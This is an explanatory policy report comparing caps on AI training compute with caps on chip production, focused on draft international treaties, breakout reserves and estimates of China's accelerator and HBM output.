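# Capping AI chip production or capping training use in states that make their own chips

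## What a compute cap can limit, and why domestic chip plants matter

A compute cap limits the computing power that states or companies may put into artificial intelligence. Proposals for an international cap focus on specialised chips because the most capable AI models have so far needed very large numbers of them, and they are easier to find and count than software or ideas. No international cap is in force. Some proposals would restrict only how the chips are used, while others would also restrict how many a state may own or make.

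The difference between capping chip production and capping training use matters most for a state with its own chip plants. Such a state could obey a ban on large training runs for years while building chips for permitted work, then use those chips for banned runs. China is the main example because of how the chips work and who makes them.

### Training, inference and the units of compute

Training creates or changes a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference runs a finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. This work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses to chart the growth of models since 2010. A chip's speed is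 measured in FLOP per second.

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Huawei Ascend. Accelerators differ widely in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group, converts them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used accelerator of 2023 and 2024. The method divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because a chip's real performance can differ from its specifications.

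*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP in total, about a quarter of the estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at its peak. A thousand H100s running at half that speed would reach the limit in 10^24 ÷ (10^3 × 10^15) = 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. The ban limits the size of each run but not the number of chips, so a state with a million H100s would comply as long as it trained nothing above the limit.

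Most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to the *Summary* of verification research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that also produced the draft agreement. Other states would therefore need a way to check any claim that chips are used only for inference. Even chips that sellers have deliberately weakened can train models. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes how the Chinese company Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model on Nvidia H20s, a lower-grade chip that American export rules allowed at the time. A few newer designs, such as Groq's chips, specialise in inference. MIRI expects them to be inefficient at the main phase of training, if they work at all, but thinks a determined state might use them anyway.

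### From wafer to data centre

An accelerator begins as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. A fab is a plant that makes chips on these wafers. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the process. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned plate and etch away the exposed material, then repeat this with new layers over hundreds of steps. A second plant usually cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces, called dies, and tests them.

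The logic die does the arithmetic, but it needs fast memory to be useful for modern AI. A packaging plant mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on a thin layer of silicon wiring that connects them. The package goes onto a circuit board, the boards go into servers, and the servers go into a data centre that supplies power and cooling.

Very few companies manufacture advanced AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge logic dies for AI and combines them with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

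The stages also differ in how much of their output goes to AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four largest American accelerator designers used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. By contrast, almost all HBM and advanced packaging goes to AI. Counting the wafers that leave a logic fab would therefore give a bad estimate of accelerator output, and memory and packaging plants look like better places to count. China's proportions may differ, since these figures describe the supply chain that runs through TSMC.

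Four kinds of rule apply at different points on this chain.

| Rule | What it limits | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Training-use cap | Use: the FLOP in a training run | Data centres, while the chips are running |
| Fleet ceiling | Stock: the total computing power a state holds | Data centres, warehouses and ports of entry |
| Production quota | Flow: the accelerators or computing power a state makes in a year | Fabs, memory plants and packaging plants |
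| Fab declaration | Nothing by itself; it makes the flow visible | Chip plants, their equipment and their output records |

### Use, stock and yearly flow

The stock and the flow are linked by simple bookkeeping:

fleet at year's end = fleet at year's start + chips made at home + chips imported − chips exported − chips retired

A training-use cap limits none of these terms. A production quota limits the chips made at home but leaves the existing fleet alone. A fleet ceiling limits the fleet's total size, however the state reaches it. Under a ceiling, the state may still make new accelerators to replace old ones, so its plants keep running and its engineers keep their skills. If the ceiling counts chips, the fleet's computing power can still grow as faster models replace older ones, a gap that setting the ceiling in H100-equivalents avoids.

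A smaller complication is that chips can be stored. The Epoch AI sales figures cover all delivered chips, including some that are not yet running in any data centre. A cap that covered only working data centres would leave these chips out, and a state could build up a reserve of them.

At recent growth rates, chips made after an agreement is signed would soon provide more computing power than the chips that existed at signing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the accelerators sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. At a steady 2.5-fold pace, the last twelve months of production make up 60% of all the computing power ever produced (1 − 1/2.5), and the last two years make up 84%. This rate is worldwide and mostly reflects chips from outside China, so a Chinese fleet might grow at a different rate under an agreement.

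*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) similarly distinguishes between existing chips, new chips and chip use. Of the eight proposals it compares, two include production caps and seven include a registry of chip locations. Koopmanschap and Barten worry most about hidden capacity. They consider accelerators inside monitored facilities a largely solvable problem, since in the worst case someone can cut the power to the whole site. That seems right if a company cheats, but it is less convincing if a government expels the inspectors, because the site is on that government's territory.

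### Breakout time and the breakout reserve

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes breakout time as the time an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited AI activity. For a compute cap, it is useful to measure breakout time from a state's decision to break or leave the agreement until it has the AI system the agreement is meant to prevent. Breakout time does not end when the state crosses the FLOP limit, because a state with a thousand H100s could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in twelve days and still be far from having a system that changes the balance of power.

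That time depends partly on two hardware quantities. One is the breakout reserve, the chips that a state holds lawfully under the agreement and could turn to forbidden training. The other is surge capacity, the number of accelerators its plants could make per year once it stopped observing limits. The time also depends on software and skilled people, which a cap on chips does not limit.

Scher and colleagues address the objection that their draft leaves too large a reserve. They write that if the parties decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain behind them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They nevertheless let the chips remain, to preserve the use of today's AI, and say they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce would be enough. This judgement is as much about politics as about hardware, so a reader who doubts the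 willingness to enforce has reason to want a smaller reserve.

The objection gets stronger as compute grows. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, during which both keep adding compute. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. Two years in, it would need only 5.74 months, even if neither side had broken a rule until then and the capability gap had not changed. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario rather than an estimate, and assumes that installed compute doubles every six months. Epoch AI's figure of 2.6-fold growth over the past year implies a doubling time of nearly nine months, so the catch-up time would probably shrink more slowly than in Gan's example.

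### States that import chips and states that make them

If a state that imports all its accelerators leaves the agreement, its suppliers can stop deliveries, and it is left with the chips it already has. Those chips keep running but fall behind newer ones. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. An importer can therefore be dangerous for a while after it leaves, but its stock of chips has a known size and does not grow.

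A state with indigenous fabs, meaning fabs it controls and can run without foreign consent, can keep adding to whatever chip reserve it built up under the agreement. Other states would have to slow it by means other than withholding chips.

China's recent experience shows that a supply cut-off can greatly reduce deliveries to a determined buyer without stopping them. In 2024 China was a major buyer of HBM, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December. New American export controls then effectively closed that market. Yet Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of the country's total computing power.

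A state that imports its chips cannot quickly start making its own. The *International AI Safety Report* gives three to five years as the typical time to build a fab, and *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also finds that new manufacturing capacity takes years. Any increase in chip production in the first year or two after a breakout would therefore come mostly from plants that already existed. This is the main reason to care about fabs that a state builds while it is still complying.

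### Why China is the hard case

Most of the world's leading or near-leading fabs are in five places, with exceptions such as Intel's plant in Ireland. Taiwan has most of TSMC's plants, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* attributes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips to TSMC. South Korea has Samsung's logic fabs and two of the three big HBM makers. The United States has Intel's plants and TSMC's new ones in Arizona. Japan has a TSMC plant and Rapidus, a state-backed newcomer working towards leading-edge production. China has SMIC, which makes dies for Huawei.

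Outside China, these producers depend on one another. A fab in Taiwan or Arizona needs Dutch lithography machines, and a finished accelerator needs memory that mostly comes from Korea. If one of these governments left an agreement, the others could withhold something it could not quickly replace. The UN board's case for governing AI through compute rests partly on this concentration, and Barnett and Scher warn that domestic chip production could eventually end it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) urges states to build advanced AI chip plants at home, so that a crisis over Taiwan cannot cut off their supply. A state that fully followed this advice would also be harder to cut off if it broke a treaty.

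China has gone furthest in building a separate supply chain, largely because export controls left it little choice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that after official Nvidia exports paused, Huawei became a bigger supplier of computing power to China than Nvidia, at least by rated speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that Chinese firms also make an older generation of HBM and had plans to ship the next one by 2026. Output is still small, with Huawei accounting for roughly 6% of the world's accelerators in 2025. But Scher and colleagues consider China one of the two states whose participation is essential to any agreement, so negotiators cannot leave it out and deal with its fabs later.

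Beijing could make the same complaint about Washington. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. A training-use cap would leave both countries with a reserve of computing power, and the American reserve would initially be several times larger. A production quota that applied only to Chinese fabs would lock in that difference, and it is hard to imagine China accepting that.

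It is unclear whether a training-use cap leaves a reserve of chips big enough to defeat its purpose, and whether limiting production is worth the drawbacks. A production quota would reduce the compute available for permitted inference at a time when, as CNAS reports, supply already falls short of demand. It would also bring foreign inspectors into plants that a government may regard as strategic secrets. Without a quota, the parties avoid both problems, but they have to rely on detecting a breakout early and responding in time. By then, the chip fleet may be much larger than the one they had in mind when they signed.

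## What the draft agreements would cap

The most detailed text of a compute cap is the MIRI draft, which Scher and colleagues wrote for a coalition led by the United States and China. It bans large training runs and requires a register of chips and monitoring of chip plants. It doesn't limit how many chips a state may own, and it leaves any limit on production to a later decision that either the United States or China could block. A signatory with its own chip plants could therefore build up a breakout reserve of chips without breaking the agreement, although inspectors would see it doing so.

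### A ban on training and a register of chips

Besides the ban above 10^24 FLOP, Article IV of the draft regulates smaller training runs. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it in advance, submit its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and obtain written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so a treaty cannot withdraw them, but it can try to limit how much people improve them.

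A limit on total FLOP is hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. Article V therefore requires each state to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility within 120 days, and to update its register of these clusters every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak 8-bit speed, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a cluster too small to require registration is of little use for banned training. A declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could cross the limit in under three hours, but it complies as long as inspectors can confirm that it does only permitted work.

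Article V does not limit the number of chips in the register. The closest it comes is a rule against spreading chips over more sites than inspectors can watch. States must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and must count broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Each side could at least learn from these records how large the other's reserve was. The records would also make it easier to add a fleet ceiling later, since the accounting would already exist.

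Article VI requires new chips to be monitored from the time a plant makes the logic die or the high-bandwidth memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, until the finished chip is in a declared cluster. If inspectors cannot track a plant's output, the plant must stop making AI chips until the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's inspection agency, declares the monitoring acceptable. This gives a state a strong reason to admit inspectors, because it could not lawfully make AI chips without them. There is no limit on how many chips a state may make under monitoring.

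The draft does not specify who decides that tracking has failed. That could cause trouble because the United States and China may each veto the technical body's decisions. Under a literal reading, China could veto a finding that one of its fabs was untrackable, and the United States could veto the declaration allowing it to restart.

### The optional production limit

Article VI, paragraph 7, allows the Executive Council, the draft's governing body, to limit yearly chip production so that no state can stockpile chips for a breakout, a danger that a training-use cap leaves open. This is the draft's only production quota, and the Council does not have to impose it. A limit would also be hard to adopt because new measures need the consent of both initial Council members, the United States and China. If either refuses, production continues without a limit.

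A government planning a breakout would refuse a limit, but so might an honest one short of chips for permitted inference, and the other side would have trouble telling them apart. Stockpiling becomes a worry when a state's chip output is growing quickly, which is also when that state would give up most by agreeing to a limit. The same consensus rule applies to challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites), so either power could also block an inspection on its own territory.

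Paragraph 7 seems to be a late addition. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, apparently an earlier version, is on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That draft's article on chip production has the same tracking rules and halt for plants that inspectors cannot track, but it ends at paragraph 6 and sets no limit on output.

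That version also has a different governing body. Its 15 members include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and it takes most decisions by majority vote. A majority could have outvoted China, but that version had no production limit to vote on. The later draft includes a limit, which China can block. Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council reflects who holds power over AI and can change the rules faster because it has few members. Both points seem right, but neither makes a production limit more likely.

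Negotiators who wanted a dependable limit could write a yearly cap into the treaty and require consensus to raise it. Each state could then veto the other's expansion, whereas paragraph 7 lets it veto a restriction on itself. But the parties would have to agree on the cap before they signed, when they know least about each other's plants.

### Stricter rules for chipmaking equipment

The draft restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more strictly than sales of chips. Chip sales between parties have a presumption of approval, but equipment sales have no such presumption and need the consensus of the Executive Council, which must weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the agreement.

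This is because a chip is useful for a few years, while a plant can keep producing chips for much longer. The notes on chip production in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies call it "especially concerning" if a country joins the treaty, builds up an AI chip supply chain as a member and then withdraws. The drafters therefore seem to have had this danger in mind before they added a production limit.

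The equipment rule could be enough to prevent that outcome in a state without fabs, since such a state could not build a supply chain without foreign machines. It does much less in a state that already has fabs, because it covers sales and transfers but not installed machines, which can run at full capacity for years. It could slow the construction of new plants, even those that use domestic machines, because it also applies to transfers "within" a party. A Chinese toolmaker would need American consent to supply a Chinese fab, so Beijing would have obvious reasons to want the word "within" removed.

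Defining AI chipmaking equipment is also a problem. The draft's list includes machines for lithography, deposition, etching, testing and advanced packaging, and much of this equipment can also make phone processors. The website version doesn't restrict trade between parties in equipment for other advanced chips. A state could buy machines for phone processors, use them for that purpose while it complied, and switch to making accelerators when it left the agreement. Scher and colleagues leave the exact list of controlled equipment to an annex that nobody has written, and which could matter as much as paragraph 7 for a country like China.

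Article VIII also affects what a state's plants could do after a breakout. It restricts research into better fabrication of AI chips and into faster or more efficient chip designs. If states obeyed it, they could increase surge capacity only by building more plants of the existing kind. Such a freeze favours whoever is ahead when it begins, currently TSMC and its customers.

Under Article XV, a withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. On paper, this prevents a state from leaving with a reserve of chips or the means to rebuild one. But it depends on the departing government's cooperation, and a government set on breakout could expel the inspectors without giving notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the measures go beyond anything they readily found in earlier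 treaties. Article XII backs up these measures by permitting sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

They also list ways to make withdrawal harder. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each side permanently shut off the other's clusters. New chips could carry locks that stop them from working unless several states keep renewing a licence. States could keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. Any of these would shrink the usable reserve without reducing the number of chips. They would be less effective against chips made after a breakout, because a state that controls its own fabs could leave out the locks.

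### The case for keeping the chips, and the case against

Scher and colleagues considered stopping chip production or destroying existing chips, and rejected both. They want to preserve today's AI and the work that new chips could do in medicine, science and other permitted fields. They also see access to chips as an incentive to join the agreement, since only members could make and own AI chips, under supervision. Because they trust monitoring, they do not think a longer breakout time is "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips".

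They do write that the parties could ban production of all new AI chips if it proved impossible to monitor plants and prevent smuggling. Inspectors would still have to visit the plants to check that they had closed or were making only other kinds of chips. A complete ban would therefore remove some of the accounting, but foreign inspectors would still need access to Chinese plants.

The opposing case is that a lack of chips delays a breakout, while monitoring only reveals it. A state with no accelerators and no plants to make them would first have to build a chip industry, which Scher and colleagues describe as slow and conspicuous. They estimate a decade or more, assuming that the parties dismantle the supply chain as well as the chips. That condition is essential for China, because destroying every accelerator in the country would reduce the breakout reserve to zero but leave surge capacity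 untouched, so the fabs could begin replacing the chips at once. A delay of many years would require the parties to close or convert the plants too, which no state with a chip industry would do lightly.

One of the draft's own arguments also supports a smaller fleet. Scher and colleagues reasonably argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This is their reply to critics who see little point in tracking down existing chips because new production will soon outnumber them. If a government expels the inspectors, every chip it owns becomes unmonitored, so by the same reasoning the size of the monitored fleet also matters, unless other states can disable it quickly.

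Better software would make any reserve more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a fleet of chips that had not grown could do the work of one 27 times as large. The draft therefore restricts both training and research on AI algorithms. Its other limits would keep their intended effect only if the research ban held, and that ban is probably harder to verify than a count of chips.

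The choice between the two positions depends on how quickly other states would respond to a breakout. If they could stop it within weeks, destroying the chips would waste a lot of useful hardware. If they would need a year to agree on a response, the draft leaves too many chips in place.

### Quotas by country

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that could stop AI training above a chosen threshold. Production limits would be a regular part of this system. Countries or blocs would receive quotas for high-performance AI chips and divide them among their manufacturers, and a company would need a licence to produce above set thresholds. Governments could change the quotas in response to demand, new risk assessments, political tension or existing stockpiles. One model for the plan is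 the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs according to expected legitimate use.

Linking quotas to stockpiles is useful because a quota that fell as a state's reserve rose would work partly as a fleet ceiling. But Al Ramiah and colleagues do not develop the idea, and they give no figures for the quotas or a formula for adjusting them. They also describe the limit mainly as a number of chips, with no allowance for faster models. A maker could also design chips just below the threshold for "high-performance" and produce those without limit.

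Alongside the quotas, all makers of high-performance chips would register their plants and report how many chips they produced, of what kind and for whom. They would enter each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital record, which national regulators and international teams would compare with factory output and shipments. A second register would track critical equipment and materials, such as extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, chip design software and tools for making high-bandwidth memory.

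The plan is weakest where a state has its own supply chain. Al Ramiah and colleagues name the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of quota-holders, but not China. Their penalties include fines, the loss of production licences and exclusion from foreign tools and design software. Losing foreign tools would badly hurt a fab in Arizona or South Korea. It would hurt a Chinese fab less as China learned to make more of its own tools, and export controls already deny Chinese fabs some of the most advanced ones. If China stayed outside the system, quotas would slow the other producers while China's output continued to grow.

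Production caps are uncommon in the wider literature. Only two of the eight proposals in the July 2026 survey by Koopmanschap and Barten include them, the MIRI draft and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. Those two are also the only ones with export controls on fab equipment. Six of the eight include some tracking of chip production, and three include fab inspections.

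Four of the eight works study verification and do not propose a complete agreement, so it is unsurprising that they set no production limit. Of the four that do specify training thresholds, two include a production cap. The survey counts the optional power in paragraph 7 and the standing quotas of Al Ramiah and colleagues as the same policy, though they would have very different effects. It does not list fab inspections for either proposal, although both would put chip plants under outside monitoring.

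The other two proposals with training thresholds are *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, both from 2025. Both proposals limit the size of a training run and the speed of a single cluster.

| Proposal | Training run banned above | Limit on a cluster | Limit on chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Must be declared above 16 H100-equivalents | Optional, by US-China consensus |
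| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No fixed limit | Quotas for countries or blocs |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | Banned above 10^19 FLOP per second | None |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Banned above 10^20 FLOP per second | None |

The training limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The speed limits correspond to roughly 10,000 H100s under Miotti and colleagues' proposal and 100,000 under Aguirre's, at the 16-bit precision that the MIRI draft uses to define an H100-equivalent. A cluster running at the maximum lawful speed would need about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP under Miotti's rule and nearly four months under Aguirre's. The speed limits slow a secret violation inside one facility, but they do not limit how many clusters a state may own, so a state could build dozens of lawful clusters and link them after leaving the agreement.

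Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in the eight proposals into 34 categories, from satellite surveillance to remote shutdown switches, but none is a fleet ceiling, a limit on the total computing power a state may hold. This is surprising, since nearly all of the proposals would create the registry that such a ceiling needs.

Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly unconcerned about new production because, they argue, the world has so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers that the parties could halt all output if monitoring failed. That is technically plausible, but their analysis excludes questions of sovereignty and does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Halting Chinese production would require either the Chinese government's consent or force against it.

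### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it would be hard to include in a treaty led by the United States and China because China claims it as its own territory and most states do not recognise it as a country. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the AI agreement without signing it, through formal declarations and inspections, following the precedent of its nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with Taiwan and the United States.

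Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI chips and chip plants that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The draft also seeks to deny chipmaking equipment to non-parties. Applying these rules to Taiwan as a non-party would shut down the main source of the world's AI chips. The arrangement would therefore have to give Taiwan the rights of a party without formally making it one.

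If Taiwan had those rights, Beijing would gain a say over Taiwan's chip industry. The Executive Council would have to agree by consensus to any new lithography machines for TSMC and to any change in yearly output under paragraph 7. China could refuse to limit its own fabs unless the Council also limited TSMC's. Because TSMC makes most of the chips that American companies use, such a deal would restrict the United States far more than a cap on plants on American soil would. That might make a production limit more attractive to Beijing, but it would give Washington and Taipei good reason to resist one.

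Al Ramiah and colleagues avoid the veto by listing Taiwan as a separate quota-holder alongside the United States and Japan. China would probably object to that wording before anyone discussed the size of a quota. Their plan also leaves open whether a chip that TSMC makes for an American company counts against Taiwan's quota or America's. If chips counted against the quota of the place where they were made, the United States could keep its own quota small and still import a large fleet. A production quota would therefore also need a ceiling on fleet size to treat the United States and China alike.

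## Estimates of China's chip output and fleet

To set a production quota or a fleet ceiling, negotiators would need to know roughly how many accelerators China makes and owns. China publishes neither number, and outside estimates rest on factory capacity, sales figures, court cases and a fair amount of guesswork. They suggest that Chinese companies will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and that the fleet inside China was about 1.8 million at the end of 2025, roughly a ninth of what large American companies owned. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits Chinese output. Most of the HBM in Huawei's accelerators has come from abroad, and the stockpile is running out.

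### Output in 2025 and 2026

Suppliers shipped about 4 million accelerator cards in China in 2025, of which Chinese companies made 1.65 million, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei shipped 812,000, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin 116,000 each. In a study of Huawei's supply chain, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000.

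Counting cards overstates the smaller makers' share of China's computing power because their chips are slower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology, implies that Huawei's Ascend 910C is equivalent to 0.77 of an H100, a Cambricon chip to 0.26 and a T-Head chip to 0.15. Huawei made about half of the cards China produced in 2025, but on Epoch AI's assumption it accounted for about 80% of those cards' total computing power.

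Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI calculates this total from the memory available for each accelerator model.

| Model | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
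| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column is the number of units multiplied by each chip's rated speed. Its sum is slightly below Epoch AI's total because of rounding. The two 950 models use the same logic dies and differ mainly in their memory. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips would contain HBM from Chinese plants.

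Epoch AI's estimate for the 950PR, which makes up half of all the units, comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. Both reports may reflect the same company plans, so the match is weaker support than an independent source would give.

There is less evidence on the other makers. The market researcher TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI chips to grow more than 83% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. If that rate applied to all the cards in IDC's count, Chinese companies would ship about 3 million in 2026. Cambricon would ship about 210,000, or perhaps more, since analysts expect it to gain market share. If Huawei still accounts for 80% of the computing power, the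 national total is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

In 2025 the US Commerce Department projected that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, a figure repeated in a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). Huawei made about four times as many. The projection covered only chips made "indigenously", but much of Huawei's 2025 output used stockpiled dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Because it left out chips made with these parts, the projection was a poor guide to how many accelerators China would gain. Chinese HBM was so scarce that year that the projection may have been too high for indigenous chips.

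### From wafers to finished accelerators

Estimating output from logic wafers greatly overstates how many chips Huawei can finish. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. It expected Ascend chips to need at most 20,000 of those wafers.

Each Ascend 950 contains two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres. By the usual geometric formula, about 143 dies of that size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. Many will have defects. SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of dies that work, but Epoch AI gives an illustration in which 70% of Huawei's phone processors, at 137 square millimetres, are good. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and the same density of defects would leave 0.7^(400/137), or about 35%, of the Ascend dies usable. If packaging then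 ruins a fifth of the assembled chips, a year's output is:

20,000 wafers × 12 months × 143 dies × 0.35 ÷ 2 dies per chip × 0.8 = 4.8 million accelerators

The middle estimate works out to about 20 accelerators per wafer. If SMIC had twice as many defects, total output would fall to 1.7 million accelerators, and with half as many it would rise to 8.2 million. Even the lowest estimate exceeds the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026. At 20 accelerators per wafer, those Ascend 950s would need about 4,500 wafers a month, less than a tenth of SMIC's forecast capacity.

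The same calculation for memory gives a far smaller number. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI treats 30,000 as the rate reached in December and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished accelerator. These two adjustments reduce the number of wafers that count towards 2026 from 360,000 to about 90,000. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's HBM, plus everything from XMC, a smaller maker with a tenth of CXMT's output. That gives Huawei about 76,500 wafers, which Epoch AI's model estimates is enough for 240,000 accelerators, or roughly three per wafer.

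Most of the uncertainty about finished chips therefore comes from the supply of usable HBM. Without the timing adjustments, the model would give nearly a million accelerators with Chinese HBM instead of 240,000. Logic yield is also poorly known, but no value in the range above would change the number of finished chips, because memory would run out first. Packaging could limit production more than memory does, in which case Epoch AI's figures for domestic production would be upper bounds.

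### The foreign stockpile

China made its AI chips in 2025 with memory it had bought earlier. Chinese companies acquired about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of them, or 10.4 million. An Ascend 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight. Allowing for packaging losses, the 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026, and HBM smuggled in 2025 is enough for another 150,000.

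Huawei also obtained about $500 million worth of advanced logic wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Epoch AI expects the stockpiles to run out by the end of 2026. After that, Huawei's output of its better chips will depend on what Chinese memory plants can make and what smugglers can bring in.

Estimates of smuggled HBM are especially weak. Epoch AI calls its own estimate "highly speculative". It took the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly supplied the trade, treated the revenue above their normal sales as smuggling, and divided that excess by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

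### Is the memory shortage easing?

The memory shortage showed little sign of easing by December 2026. In September, Huawei raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20% to 50% more than it had quoted two months earlier, according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. In late November, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping accelerators with HBM of its own design but had not named the manufacturer.

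Downing's account is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators containing Chinese HBM in 2026. Either Huawei has a supplier that outsiders have not identified, or the figure is too high. In early December, Huawei even asked prospective buyers of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own HBM (Peddie 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*). Huawei's researchers plan to present a conference paper in February 2027 on a new HBM design with a connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the current standard, but a design at that stage is still some way from mass production.

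The reason to expect relief is CXMT's expansion. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to reach 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 a year later. With the same five-month delay, accelerators finished in 2027 would use the roughly 385,000 memory wafers started from August 2026 to July 2027. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls to 70% in 2027. At three accelerators per wafer, Huawei could then make about 900,000 of its 950DT chips, or some 450,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times the 2026 figure.

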